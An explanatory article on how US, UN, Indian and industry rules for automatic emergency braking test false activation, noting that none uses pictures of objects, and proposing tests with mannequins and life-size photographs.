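The US rule on automatic emergency braking does not test how systems respond to pictures of objects. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* describes two tests for false activation, both in daylight at 80 km/h. In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind that covers holes during roadworks. In the other, it passes between two stationary imitation cars 4.5 metres apart. The system fails if it adds 0.25 g or more (about 2.5 metres per second squared) to the deceleration that manual braking would produce.

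The test conditions also exclude the places where pictures usually appear. Apart from the specified equipment, no vehicle or stationary object may be within 7.4 metres of either side of the car's path, and the car may not pass under an overhead sign. These rules make the results easier to repeat, but they exclude buses, bus stops and most roadside posters.

Adding a picture to the test without changing the 0.25 g braking limit might not be enough. The Tesla that slowed from 18 to 14 miles per hour for a projected pedestrian would have passed if it braked steadily for more than about three quarters of a second, because its deceleration would have stayed below the limit. A limit on lost speed would catch such gentle braking.

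False braking in real traffic has more causes than the two tests cover. Land Line's *NHTSA*, an article in a trucking magazine, reports that drivers have blamed the shadow of an overpass, which is also a flat pattern on the road. It adds that NHTSA, the US regulator, is investigating 18 complaints that certain trucks braked with no obstacle on the road.

NHTSA may have time to add a picture test to its automatic emergency braking rule. The rule currently applies to most new cars from September 2029, and CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports a proposal to move that date to September 2031. But the other changes that FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* describes concern speed tolerances and malfunction detection, not pictures.

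UN Regulation 152, the automatic braking rule used in many countries outside the US, also has scenarios for false reactions. According to the vehicle-rules website GlobalAutoRegs, the original scenarios came from a regulation for heavy vehicles on highways, and nobody had verified that they suited lighter vehicles in towns. Japan then proposed tolerances for placing vehicles and pedestrian dummies, and GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* lists a revised set of scenarios in force since September 2021. The references to vehicles and dummies suggest that the scenarios use solid targets and no pictures, but some of the revised scenarios may differ.

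India's version, the Automotive Industry Standards Committee's *AIS 185* (2026), says that false braking should not be so common that it encourages drivers to switch the system off. This is a sensible aim, but the statement gives no rate for a laboratory to test.

It is less clear whether Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for European buyers, now includes pictures in its tests. Version 4.5 of its *AEB LSS VRU Test Protocol* has sections for pedestrians, bicyclists and motorcyclists, but it is an older version and does not show what the current protocols cover.

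ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design has limits. This fits Nassi and colleagues' account of phantoms, which they say are not bugs. Manufacturers following the standard look for conditions that trigger such hazards and test them, but there is no fixed list of scenes for every car. A manufacturer could use the standard to justify a thorough picture test, but only if its engineers identify pictures as a possible trigger.

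### Targets that are themselves imitations

To test whether cars brake for people, testers use soft targets that a car can hit without much damage. ISO 19206 specifies these targets, and NIST lists the standard's part on pedestrian targets among the documents that the US rule incorporates. According to CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces US regulations, the adult mannequin must simulate a pedestrian's appearance and radar reflection. The original 2020 text of UN Regulation 152 allows either an ordinary production car or a soft car target in the vehicle tests, but requires a soft target in the pedestrian tests.

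A system that could perfectly tell a living person from an imitation, and braked only for the person, would therefore fail, because it would recognise the mannequin as an imitation and drive into it. This rules out some checks that seem attractive for faces, such as looking for a pulse or skin texture. It would also rule out a vision-language model if the car kept driving whenever the model answered "mannequin".

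The requirement to stop is still reasonable, because a mannequin in the road is a solid obstacle and the software might have mistaken a person for one. A shape-based check should accept a mannequin and reject a distant poster beside the road, if it can measure the shape in time.

Checks based on movement could have trouble with the US stationary-pedestrian test, where the mannequin faces away from the car and its legs stay still. The background shifts behind the mannequin as the car approaches at up to 55 km/h, but the mannequin itself doesn't move in a way that EyeDAS or a pose check could detect. A check that looks for signs of printing might dismiss a soft car target as a picture, because its windows and lights are typically printed on a flexible cover.

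Manufacturers also have a strong incentive to make their detectors accept these targets. If they add many images of mannequins labeled "person" to the training data, the detector learns to accept a human outline without living detail, which could also make it more likely to mistake posters for people. No published test appears to have measured this effect.

A team could measure robustness to pictures by adding a mannequin to the matched scenes. While a human driver keeps the car at a safe distance, the team can compare the detector's responses to a real person, the mannequin and the photograph at the same spot. If the detector responds differently to the person and the mannequin, success in the official test is weaker evidence that the car will stop for people. The braking tests can then use the mannequin and a life-size photograph of it. Test tracks would need to add only a print and a board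 to the equipment they already own.
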